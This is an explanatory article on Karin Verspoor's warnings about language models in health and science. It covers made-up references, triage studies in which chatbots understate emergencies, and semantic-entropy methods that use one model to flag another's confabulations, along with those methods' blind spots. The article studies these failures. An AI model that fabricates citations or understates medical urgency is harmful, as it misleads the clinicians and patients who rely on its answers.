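# Karin Verspoor on the reliability of AI language models in health and science

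## Who is Karin Verspoor, and what has she said in public about language models?

Karin Verspoor is dean of computing at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia, and a computational linguist, a researcher who builds software to analyse human language. Most of her work uses such software to extract information from patient records and research articles in medicine and biology. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, she has also commented in public on large language models (from here on, language models), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them answer questions and write, and ChatGPT runs on one. Verspoor has repeatedly warned that these systems produce made-up information, and that doctors and scientists have begun to rely on them before anyone has properly measured how often this happens.

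### Career

Verspoor took her first degree at Rice University in Houston. In a 2024 interview for ATN's *Under the Microscope*, a series from a network of Australian universities, she said her double major there in computer science and cognitive sciences led her to her field by making her want to combine the two. She then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in cognitive science and natural language at the University of Edinburgh, according to her author profile at The Conversation, a news site where academics write for general readers. She also spent a year as a research fellow at Macquarie University in Sydney, nearly five years in start-ups during the American technology bubble, and five years at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

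Her move into medicine is clearest in her work at the University of Colorado School of Medicine, where she was part of a centre for computational pharmacology. In December 2011 she moved to Melbourne to join NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology, and became its scientific director for health and life sciences. According to RMIT University's *Karin Verspoor* profile, she became an associate professor at the University of Melbourne in March 2014, a full professor in January 2017 and a dean at RMIT in February 2021. She still held that post in late November 2026, when RMIT's *People* page listed her as head of the School of Computing Technologies. She has also been a Distinguished Professor since 1 January 2026, a title the university announced in *Newly awarded Distinguished Professorships recognise excellence in research and leadership*.

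Verspoor's research is in biomedical text mining. In an example from her talk *Impacts of GenAI on Research*, a sentence in a paper reports that mutations in a gene called Aqp2 lead to "improper trafficking of the mutant water pore". Text-mining software links "Aqp2" to that gene's entry in a database, "trafficking" to the standard term "transport", and "water pore" to "water channel activity". A computer can then find the paper for someone whose search used none of its words. Making these links is hard because scientists phrase the same idea in many ways. For example, what a standard vocabulary of biology calls "membrane budding" appears in articles as "vesicle formation", or as the ability of a cell "to vesiculate".

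In work of this kind, a reader can check each result because the label appears next to the sentence it came from. A chatbot's answer often comes without a source sentence, which is probably part of why a text miner would be uneasy about it. Verspoor is familiar with language models, though. The student projects that RMIT lists under her supervision include one on using them for systematic reviews (studies that collect and weigh all the research on one medical question) and another on how they handle numbers.

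Verspoor co-founded the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, a collective of more than 100 universities, companies, professional bodies and health services, and leads its branch in the state of Victoria. According to Macquarie University's *Australia must benefit from AI in healthcare*, her two 2023 co-authors, Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University and David Hansen of the national science agency CSIRO, are also founding members. This affiliation bears on how to read her health articles, because both articles the three wrote in June 2023 recommend the alliance's own roadmap for AI in Australian hospitals and clinics.

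### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the slightly longer text. A whole answer comes out this way, one token at a time, and its probability is the product of the steps:

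P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it.

The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the hidden next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the correct token would have scored higher. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one of the same length.

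In *We need to chat about artificial intelligence* (2023), Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen wrote that the first ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, or about 385 million pages of Microsoft Word. People also guided it with sample responses and feedback. They called the language models of that time "story tellers, not truth tellers" because the models represent how people use language to talk about the world, but not the world itself. They added that every such complaint about the technology's limits is "hostage to progress".

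Prediction of this sort gives true answers much of the time, because people repeatedly write true things about well-known subjects in similar words. Peter Dalsgaard, a professor of interaction design at Aarhus University, told the university newspaper Omnibus that the more text there is on a subject, the likelier a correct answer is. Models learn grammar and tone from every document in the training text, while a particular fact about a rare disease may appear in three documents or in none. An answer about that disease can therefore be wrong and still read as well as any other, so the prose doesn't warn the reader. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* reported that chatbots tend to present all their claims with uniform confidence. In the same article, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch said that to a language model there is no difference between something true and something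 that is not, which is a little too strong, because the probabilities do carry some information about how well supported an answer is. The error-detection method that Verspoor reviewed for *Nature* in 2024 uses that information.

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a trial of melatonin in patients recovering from a broken hip, and gets this:

> Marlowe J, Singh P, Okafor T (2017). Low-dose melatonin for sleep disturbance after hip fracture: a randomised trial. *Journal of Geriatric Sleep Medicine*, 12(3), 201–209.

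The paper does not exist, but each part of the reference is a likely continuation of the part before it. Surnames and initials follow a request for a source, a year follows the names, titles in this field often end with "a randomised trial", and nine pages is a plausible length for an article. For a famous paper, the same authors, title and page numbers appear together many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For an obscure topic, the model has learned what references generally look like but has not learned a specific one to give.

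Chatbots do invent references. UTS's *A 'hallucinating' research assistant?* describes invented references that looked convincing at first because they named real academics and their titles had the right scientific tone. According to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, researchers at Deakin University had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions and checked all 176 citations. They found that 19.9% were completely fabricated and that 45.4% of the 141 real ones contained inaccuracies. The headline's "more than half" combines the fabricated citations with the inaccurate ones.

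In her slides on AI in research, Verspoor mentions retrieval-augmented generation as a way to supply sources for a synthesis of the literature. This technique lets a chatbot search a database while it answers, instead of relying only on its training. She cautions that a synthesis still depends on critical reading.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Such an error is commonly called a hallucination, which is output that reads as plausible but is false, irrelevant or unsupported by its source. A confabulation is an arbitrary hallucination, meaning that the model may give a different answer if asked the same question again. Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, which carries a press release from the publisher of *Nature*, adds that confabulations often occur when the model lacks knowledge.

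The melatonin reference can show the difference. Suppose that when the model reaches the year, it gives 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018 a probability of about 25% each, then picks one at random. The result is a confabulation, and a doctor who asks four times may get four different years, and probably different authors as well. Suppose instead that one website printed a wrong reference and hundreds of others copied it. The model may then give the wrong year a probability of 95%. This is still a hallucination, but asking again will not expose it, because nearly every attempt will return the same false answer.

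Not everyone uses the words this way. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, treat "hallucination" and "confabulation" as competing metaphors for the same broad range of chatbot errors, both borrowed from descriptions of the human mind. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an August 2025 article on misinformation, uses "hallucination" for any plausible output with fabricated or inaccurate content. Verspoor herself uses the words loosely. In 2023 she and her co-authors explained "hallucinate" as making things up, and on her slides for researchers she puts the two words side by side without defining them.

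### Her public statements, 2023 to 2026

- 12 June 2023, joint article. In the *Medical Journal of Australia*, Coiera and colleagues argue that Australia is badly prepared for language models in health care. Verspoor is the second of three authors.
- 20 June 2023, joint article. Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera (2023), in *AI is already being used in health care*, bring the argument to general readers of The Conversation. The text, which CSIRO reprinted a day later as *AI in healthcare*, asks for proof that AI tools are "medical grade", meaning accurate and safe enough to use on patients.
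- July 2023, conference talk, alone. At MEDINFO, a health informatics congress in Sydney, Verspoor (2023), in *AI for healthcare*, put hallucinations at the top of her reasons why AI was not yet medical grade. She still closed by calling AI a friend, one "we must get to know better".
- June 2024, commentary in *Nature*, alone. Verspoor discusses a method that uses one language model to catch another's confabulations, and warns that this "does seem circular".
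- June 2024, two short quotations in Scientific American. She says of the same method that it covers "one little corner" of the problem, and of language models that trust in them must have a limit.
- 20 August 2024, article, alone. The Conversation's *A new 'AI scientist' can write science papers without any human input* (2024) is her criticism of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs computational experiments, and writes and reviews papers.
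- 23 September 2024, expert comment, alone. In RMIT University's *Are we ready for Dr ChatGPT?* she calls the use of general chatbots as a medical resource "dangerous", and describes text prediction as "essentially educated guesses".
- 20 October 2025, expert comment, alone. For the Australian Science Media Centre, in Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers*, she objects to AI systems as peer reviewers. The centre also quoted her briefly in a news story, AusSMC's *'Enhanced Games' of scientific research puts AI to the test*.
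- January 2026, podcast interview. She talks to Miranda Prynne about using AI in research, in an episode of Campus Talks that Times Higher Education's *Karin Verspoor* page lists under the title "Use your brain!"

The slides for her talk on generative AI in research, which supplied the gene example above, are undated, so the talk's place in this list is uncertain. They include a sample table that runs to 2024, so she cannot have given this version before then. Other talks have probably left no trace online.

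The record is small and uneven. Only two of the items, the *Nature* commentary and the piece on The AI Scientist, are full articles by Verspoor alone. Three people wrote the phrase about story tellers, with Coiera as first author, and Coiera, not Verspoor, called for a pause on AI that is not medical grade in Macquarie's press release. The slides include her headings but not what she said when presenting them.

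Verspoor's written statements warn of made-up content in general and do not dwell on made-up references, so the melatonin example illustrates the mechanism but is not hers. She comes closest in the undated slides, where she predicts that generative AI will add to "superfluous citations". Her example is a single sentence with 29 references, which is a complaint about padding. The remark in Scientific American about "fabricated" authors and titles is the journalist's. In the comments of October 2025, David Powers of Flinders University, not Verspoor, reported that AI systems had invented several papers and attributed them to him and his colleagues, and that one such case had turned up in a grant application.

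## Why does she call general chatbots dangerous for medical use?

In September 2024, British researchers reported that 20% of general practitioners were using AI in diagnosis and treatment as well as for administration. RMIT University published comments on the finding from two of its professors. Verspoor, the blunter of the two, warned that a "Dr ChatGPT" is dangerous, particularly if it is a commercial system not trained specifically for clinical knowledge. She was responding to news about doctors, but most of the evidence since then concerns patients who consult a chatbot on their own.

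Verspoor points out that general chatbots take in text from the whole internet, including "highly anecdotal information" as well as the medical literature. They also lack access to electronic health records, which show what happened to patients. She concludes that the information in them has "unclear trustworthiness", a more modest claim than saying that most of their answers are wrong. A doctor who looks up a drug in a textbook knows who wrote the entry, but usually can't tell whether a chatbot's answer about the same drug rests on a clinical trial, a forum post or a blend of the two. Human feedback during training may steer a model towards the better sources, but a user can't see how well that worked for a given question.

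### Scribes and targeted tools

Verspoor made a separate point about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. She accepted that they can do more than the dictation tools doctors have used for many years. Her remark about "educated guesses" referred to scribes, because they rely on text prediction. Older dictation software mainly turned sounds into words. A scribe also selects and phrases what goes into the note, and it can add something nobody said.

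Suppose a patient says she stopped her blood pressure tablets because of a cough. Ramipril, a common blood pressure drug, often causes a cough, so a chatbot writing the note may put "stopped ramipril because of cough". If she was taking perindopril instead, a similar drug, the note would be wrong but look just like a correct one.

Verspoor cited a study in NEJM Catalyst that documented confabulations and errors by scribes in real clinics, but she gave no error rate. She accepted that such systems can work well when developers adapt them to a specific setting, but complained of "insufficient evidence" about how well they work in practice. She also wanted research on how they affect patients' experience and clinicians' behaviour.

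Instead of general chatbots, she asked for "more targeted tools" that developers can tailor to particular types of clinical question and others can probe for accuracy and robustness. Narrow tools are easier to test. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, an example on her 2023 conference slides, researchers can collect thousands of scans with known answers and count the mistakes. Nobody can do the same for a chatbot that accepts any question in any wording, because even a large test covers a tiny share of what people will ask. She seems to have made the same case in a 2023 interview for Global AI Podcast's *AI in Health*, as the hosts' description lists the limits of GPT-4 in health care and the importance of targeted applications among the topics.

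The same slides, from Verspoor's MEDINFO talk, show how she would use such tools when a hospital has to decide whether to send a patient home. She argues against having an AI system go directly from the clinical data to the decision. She prefers separate language tools that each search the records for one thing, such as signs of infection, bad reactions to drugs or the support a patient has at home. The clinician reads the results and decides, and can take into account circumstances that the data leave out. Each result is also small enough to check. She summed this up as "Human + AI > Human > AI". This ordering is a prediction, though the slide presents it as a principle, and it would fail wherever a busy clinician simply accepted the software's output.

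### What "medical grade" requires

The June 2023 article in The Conversation gives the fullest account of the standard. Verspoor and colleagues were wary of the evidence that developers offered. They wrote that many evaluations may have a high risk of bias, meaning that the tests were too narrow.

Their remedy was to repeat the test somewhere else. If developers built a tool from a New York hospital's historical data, someone should carefully trial it with live patient data in Broome, a small town in the remote north-west of Australia, before anyone there trusts it. The patients will differ, and so will the way the clinic works. Even a tool that performs equally well in both places can mislead doctors in one of them. Take an invented tool that catches 90% of the patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. The share of its alarms that are right is

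0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of patients with the disease. When p is 20%, about 69% of the alarms are right. When p is 2%, only about 16% are, so a doctor who had learned to trust the alarms in the first hospital would be making a mistake in the second.

On her MEDINFO slides, Verspoor listed this kind of problem as "transportability". She also objected to evaluations that report only aggregate performance. A tool could be right for 95% of 900 patients but only 60% of 100 patients from a smaller group. Its overall accuracy would still be 91.5%, which doesn't show the poor results for the smaller group.

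The three authors considered the randomised controlled trial the gold standard. These trials randomly assign who gets the tool, so the groups are alike on average in every other way, and a clear difference in results is probably due to the tool. The authors also wanted clinicians to be trained to judge whether a tool is ready for routine care, and hospitals to monitor tools after introducing them.

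They rejected the idea that Australia could rely on the European Union's AI Act or US Food and Drug Administration reviews, because AI needs adapting to local practices and populations. In RMIT University's *Australia unprepared for AI in healthcare*, Verspoor argued that the country needs "algorithmic sovereignty", its own capability to produce or modify AI. This argument is about industry as much as safety, since a foreign tool that did well in a trial in Broome would meet the safety standard without Australia building or exporting anything. In the Medical Journal of Australia, Coiera and colleagues wrote that the country should build and export these technologies, and that its $1.4 billion clinical trials sector would face stiff competition from rivals using AI.

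The authors wrote that there was "no doubt" medical AI would benefit patients' health and the efficiency of the health system. Their examples included software that detects suspicious skin lesions as well as a specialist dermatologist can, and tools that predict coronary artery disease from scans or help to choose an antidepressant. They discussed chatbots mostly as a future possibility, writing that the clinical world was "abuzz" with talk of using them to answer patients' questions, improve doctors' notes or explain a diagnosis to a worried grandchild.

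However, the standard doesn't set a required level of accuracy or establish whether a tool should be compared with a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all. For someone who can't get an appointment for a week, a chatbot with a modest error rate might be an improvement.

### How often do chatbots miss an emergency?

In 2023, Coiera and colleagues predicted that chatbots would cause several harms, including delays in patients seeking care. Even a low error rate matters because so many people use chatbots. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Several teams have now tested how well chatbots do triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. Doctors worry most about under-triage, when the advice is less urgent than the case requires.

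*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product within days of its launch on 7 January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases. The team ran each case in 16 versions, collecting 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

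The result that made the news was that the chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 52% of responses (33 of 64). Those 64 responses came from only four cases, covering two conditions: asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 33, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the team tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing.

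Some press accounts misstated the error rate. Haxton (2026), in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, wrote that ChatGPT Health gave inaccurate triage advice for more than half of the cases it assessed. The published figures imply that it was wrong in about a third of the 480 responses to cases with a single correct answer. In just over half of those errors, it sent people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

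Enrico Coiera, Verspoor's co-author from 2023, then helped write a replication that weakens the 52% figure further. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. The original prompt required a one-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions, which is not how people talk to a chatbot, so the team varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately.

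| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, while under-triage on the same four emergencies ranges from 17% to 50%. In the free-text answers to patient-style messages, every answer counted as a miss advised seeing someone the same day, and often also said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models then had to assign that advice to one of the four levels, and they scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and disagreed with the original team that the asthma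 case was clearly an emergency. So 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. The replication doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, since its emergency figures are based on the same two conditions.

Broader tests give lower rates. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented psychiatric cases and found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. Of all 786 errors, 763 overestimated the urgency. The test was fairly easy for the chatbots, because the messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, and few people in a crisis would write that much. The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so asking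 how sure they were would not have exposed the errors. Clinicians' judgement is an uncertain benchmark here, since two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Two of the authors work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

The most recent of these tests is also the closest to ordinary use. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three public chatbots through their normal websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Respiratory physicians scored the free-text answers without knowing which model had written them. They judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74% of Grok 4.1's. ChatGPT understated the urgency of 4 of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, Gemini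 of 8 and Grok of 11. The team repeated all the questions about ten days later, and the clinical content of the answers was consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT and 84.7% with Grok.

"Dangerous" is a fair word for letting a chatbot decide whether to call an ambulance if even the best of the three misses 4 emergencies in 50. It fits less well for the low-risk educational questions where Xiao and colleagues think these systems may be useful. All four teams also used written cases or questions, with no real patients acting on the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to controlled studies in which real users under-reported their symptoms and misapplied even correct advice. Verspoor and her co-authors made a related point in 2023, writing that a tool's benefits and risks depend on how the clinician and the tool work together.

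### Answers to other medical questions

In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published an audit in BMJ Open. They asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reported that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, and 19.6% highly so.

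This error rate comes from deliberately difficult questions, not ordinary ones. The team chose subjects prone to misinformation and, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), used "adversarial-like" prompts meant to strain the models. One question that Fox (2026) quotes in *New study*, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?", presupposes that some are. Patients do ask leading questions like this, so the result matters. However, the team tested the chatbots in February 2025, and the companies had released newer models by the time the audit appeared.

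Fox also reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This partly fits Verspoor's point about mixed sources, since much of what people write online about diet and sport is anecdote. Vaccines fit less well, because the internet is full of false claims about them too. The chatbots may have done better on vaccines because many health authorities publish the correct answers in similar words.

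Other studies have found that chatbots do well, sometimes better than people. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, raters marked 5.36% of chatbot answers and 17.34% of expert answers as incorrect. They found no incorrect answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, both now old models. Half of the chatbots' errors were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 57% of the experts'. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found chatbot answers accurate overall, but only moderately complete and hard for lay readers to follow. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, four chatbots gave only real scientific references, though some links were broken or irrelevant.

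*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment, and the physicians did better. However, the evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings. Length was an obvious clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had a median of 77.

### Do chatbots still lack patients' records?

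Verspoor's statement that these models lack access to health records needed qualifying even in 2024. Coiera and colleagues had reported in 2023 that Epic had agreed with Microsoft to build GPT-4 into its record systems, which had covered more than 305 million patients. Verspoor was presumably thinking of public chatbots. Companies have since begun to offer consumer health assistants that can connect to a user's records, although Haxton noted in March 2026 that ChatGPT Health was not yet available in Australia.

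Ramaswamy and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much patient data helps. They wrote every case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. The added data raised the chatbot's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the benefit went to people who could safely stay at home, as the share unnecessarily sent to a doctor fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. The chatbot under-triaged 46.9% of emergencies without the added data and 56.2% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain, so there was no sign that the data made it safer for these patients.

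In one case the data seem to have done harm. A 27-year-old man told the chatbot that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

The team typed these findings into the prompt, which made the task simpler than searching years of notes, some of them outdated. Connecting a chatbot to one person's record also can't supply the "real-world clinical data" that Verspoor said was missing, if she meant what happened to large numbers of patients after treatment. Her claim about access is out of date for some products, but her doubt about what their answers are based on still applies.

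### An AI tool in a randomised trial

Medical AI can meet the trial standard that Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera set. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

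The software in this trial analysed images for one purpose, with radiologists still involved, so it is much closer to the targeted tools Verspoor asked for than to a chatbot. The result supports the first half of her "Human + AI > Human > AI", at least for mammograms, but does not show whether ChatGPT gives safe advice. Under the authors' rule about New York and Broome, an Australian clinic should still test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

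## Can one language model catch another's errors?

When a language model makes up an answer, asking again often produces a different one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this to build a test for made-up answers that works without knowing the right answer. The four researchers, all at Oxford, published it in *Nature* that June, and the journal ran a commentary by Verspoor alongside it. Their paper cites a 2022 study she co-wrote on uncertainty in models that predict a number from a text.

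The test is meant to detect confabulations, the arbitrary kind of hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### How semantic entropy works

The software first puts the same question to a model several times (ten in the main experiments), with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A second model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's in France's capital, Paris" count as one. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

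SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version gets P(c) from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answers. Some companies don't reveal those, so a simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group. It performed about as well.

Older measures computed entropy over the exact wording of answers, so they rated a model as uncertain even if it gave one correct answer phrased ten ways. Verspoor told Scientific American that the many correct ways to say the same thing are "a challenge for any system". The same difficulty affects her text-mining software.

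Suppose the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands, and seven answers mean Paris while three mean Rome. The discrete version gives −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. A developer might choose to flag anything above 0.5:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Paris, 3 Rome | 0.61 | flagged |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 | flagged |
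| 10 Paris | 0 | accepted, and right |
| 10 Rome | 0 | accepted, but wrong |

The method scores the question rather than each answer, so a high score marks the question as risky but doesn't show which answer is wrong. Scientific American wrote that the method could pick out "Rome" as the outlier, but the score can't do that. If a chatbot refused to answer the question because of a high score, it would usually be withholding "Paris", the correct answer.

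The last row is the method's blind spot. Farquhar and colleagues are open about this, and write that their method does not guarantee factuality.

### The 2024 experiments

The team tested six openly available models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five collections: trivia, general knowledge, real Google searches, elementary maths problems and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The team used 400 test questions from each. It withheld the reference passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

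One biomedical question was about what the protein STARD10 does. The correct answer is that it transfers lipids. The largest LLaMA model said that it regulates a cell-signalling pathway. When asked again, the model said variously that it shapes the cell's skeleton, controls the shuffling of genes or regulates lipid metabolism. Every answer was fluent and specific, but the differences in meaning between them were a sign that the model was wrong.

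The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over exact wording scored 0.691. A method that shows a model its own answers and prompts it to judge whether the best one is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's lead is about ten points of AUROC, not the roughly 10 percent more accuracy that Scientific American reported. Even at 0.790, it rates the wrong answer as safer in about one pair out of five. The average covers all five subjects, so it doesn't show how the method did on biomedical questions alone.

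For longer texts, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 then wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and answered each question three times. The software averaged the entropy over the six questions. This method did better than both of the methods the team compared it with, although one of them did slightly better once the system was rejecting more than a fifth of the claims.

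### Verspoor's circularity objection

In a commentary quoted in a Scimex press release, Verspoor called the approach "fighting fire with fire", since one language model does the task and a third evaluates it. She added that it "does seem circular" to use a language model to evaluate a method built on one, and that the result could be biased.

The main experiments use three models. One answers the questions, GPT-3.5 groups the answers, and GPT-4 marks them right or wrong. Verspoor's comments about evaluating a method apply best to GPT-4's role. If GPT-4's marks are biased, the 0.790 result is biased too.

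Farquhar and colleagues checked both jobs against human judgement. They write that GPT-3.5's decisions about meaning "agree well with human raters" and that GPT-4 was the best automatic marker they tried, and they give the detailed comparisons in a supplement. This answers the objection fairly well, because neither job requires knowing the truth. GPT-4 is given the reference answer and only has to classify the other answer as matching it in meaning or not. A model with no information about STARD10 can still distinguish "transfers lipids" from "shapes the cell's skeleton".

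Agreement with humans doesn't rule out bias, though, because the two models could make the same mistake on the same answer. One question in the paper was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the reference answer was 1998. Some of the model's answers gave only the year and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. If the model marking the answers made the same distinction, it would mark the full date wrong, and the false alarm would count as a success. Checking each model separately against people could miss this, even if both agreed with them nearly all the time.

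The biographies are better evidence against her objection, since people labelled all 150 claims and semantic entropy still outperformed the other methods. That test was small, but later work in radiology, in which people checked the results, also found that the method removes errors. Her worry about biased marking therefore looks mostly answered.

The objection that the method itself relies on a model to group the answers is harder to dismiss. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ by one letter, and a model that overlooked the difference would group a right answer with a wrong one. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also criticise the grouping because its result can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. They let an answer belong partly to several groups, and report more stable scores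 on general question answering.

Verspoor's other criticism, that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space", has held up better. Even perfect agreement between GPT-4 and human markers would not help catch an error that a model makes every time. She made the criticism to Scientific American, where she also said that people can trust language models "to a certain extent".

### Errors that repeat

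In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further answers all meant the same. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. The low scores partly follow from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look riskier than the repeated errors.

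More worryingly, they found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors as models grow.

Tan and colleagues also found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise errors from the internal state of the model that had answered, then added a probe on another model reading the same answer. For a small Qwen model on science questions, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with a large Llama model as the checker. A large Qwen model did nearly as well, at 0.869, so most of the gain probably came from the checker's size. Checking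 one model with another is less circular if the two make different mistakes, but anyone relying on this has to measure the overlap for the models they use.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, asked whether a system could keep its error rate below a chosen limit by declining to answer risky questions. On biomedical questions with one Mistral model, the entropy methods could not get the error rate down to 15% without refusing almost every question. Adding a probe brought the system closer to its targets. On the hardest set, open-ended medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its targets. The models were small, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and a probe needs training examples that someone has already marked.

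### Results and costs in medicine

The clearest medical test of the method is in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, by Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026). They put 706 questions about scans and other medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each. A trained medical student reviewed the answers and passed uncertain cases to two senior radiologists.

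With the stricter of two cut-offs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 499, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the paper's results for the two image collections or its stated gain of 13.5 points.) By these figures, the filter missed 79 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers and about 158, or half, of the 319 from GPT-4.1, the newer model. This fits the trend that Tan and colleagues found.

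The cut-off of 0.3 was also looser than it sounds, because Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms. It equals 0.69 nats, so the seven-to-three split between Paris and Rome would have passed.

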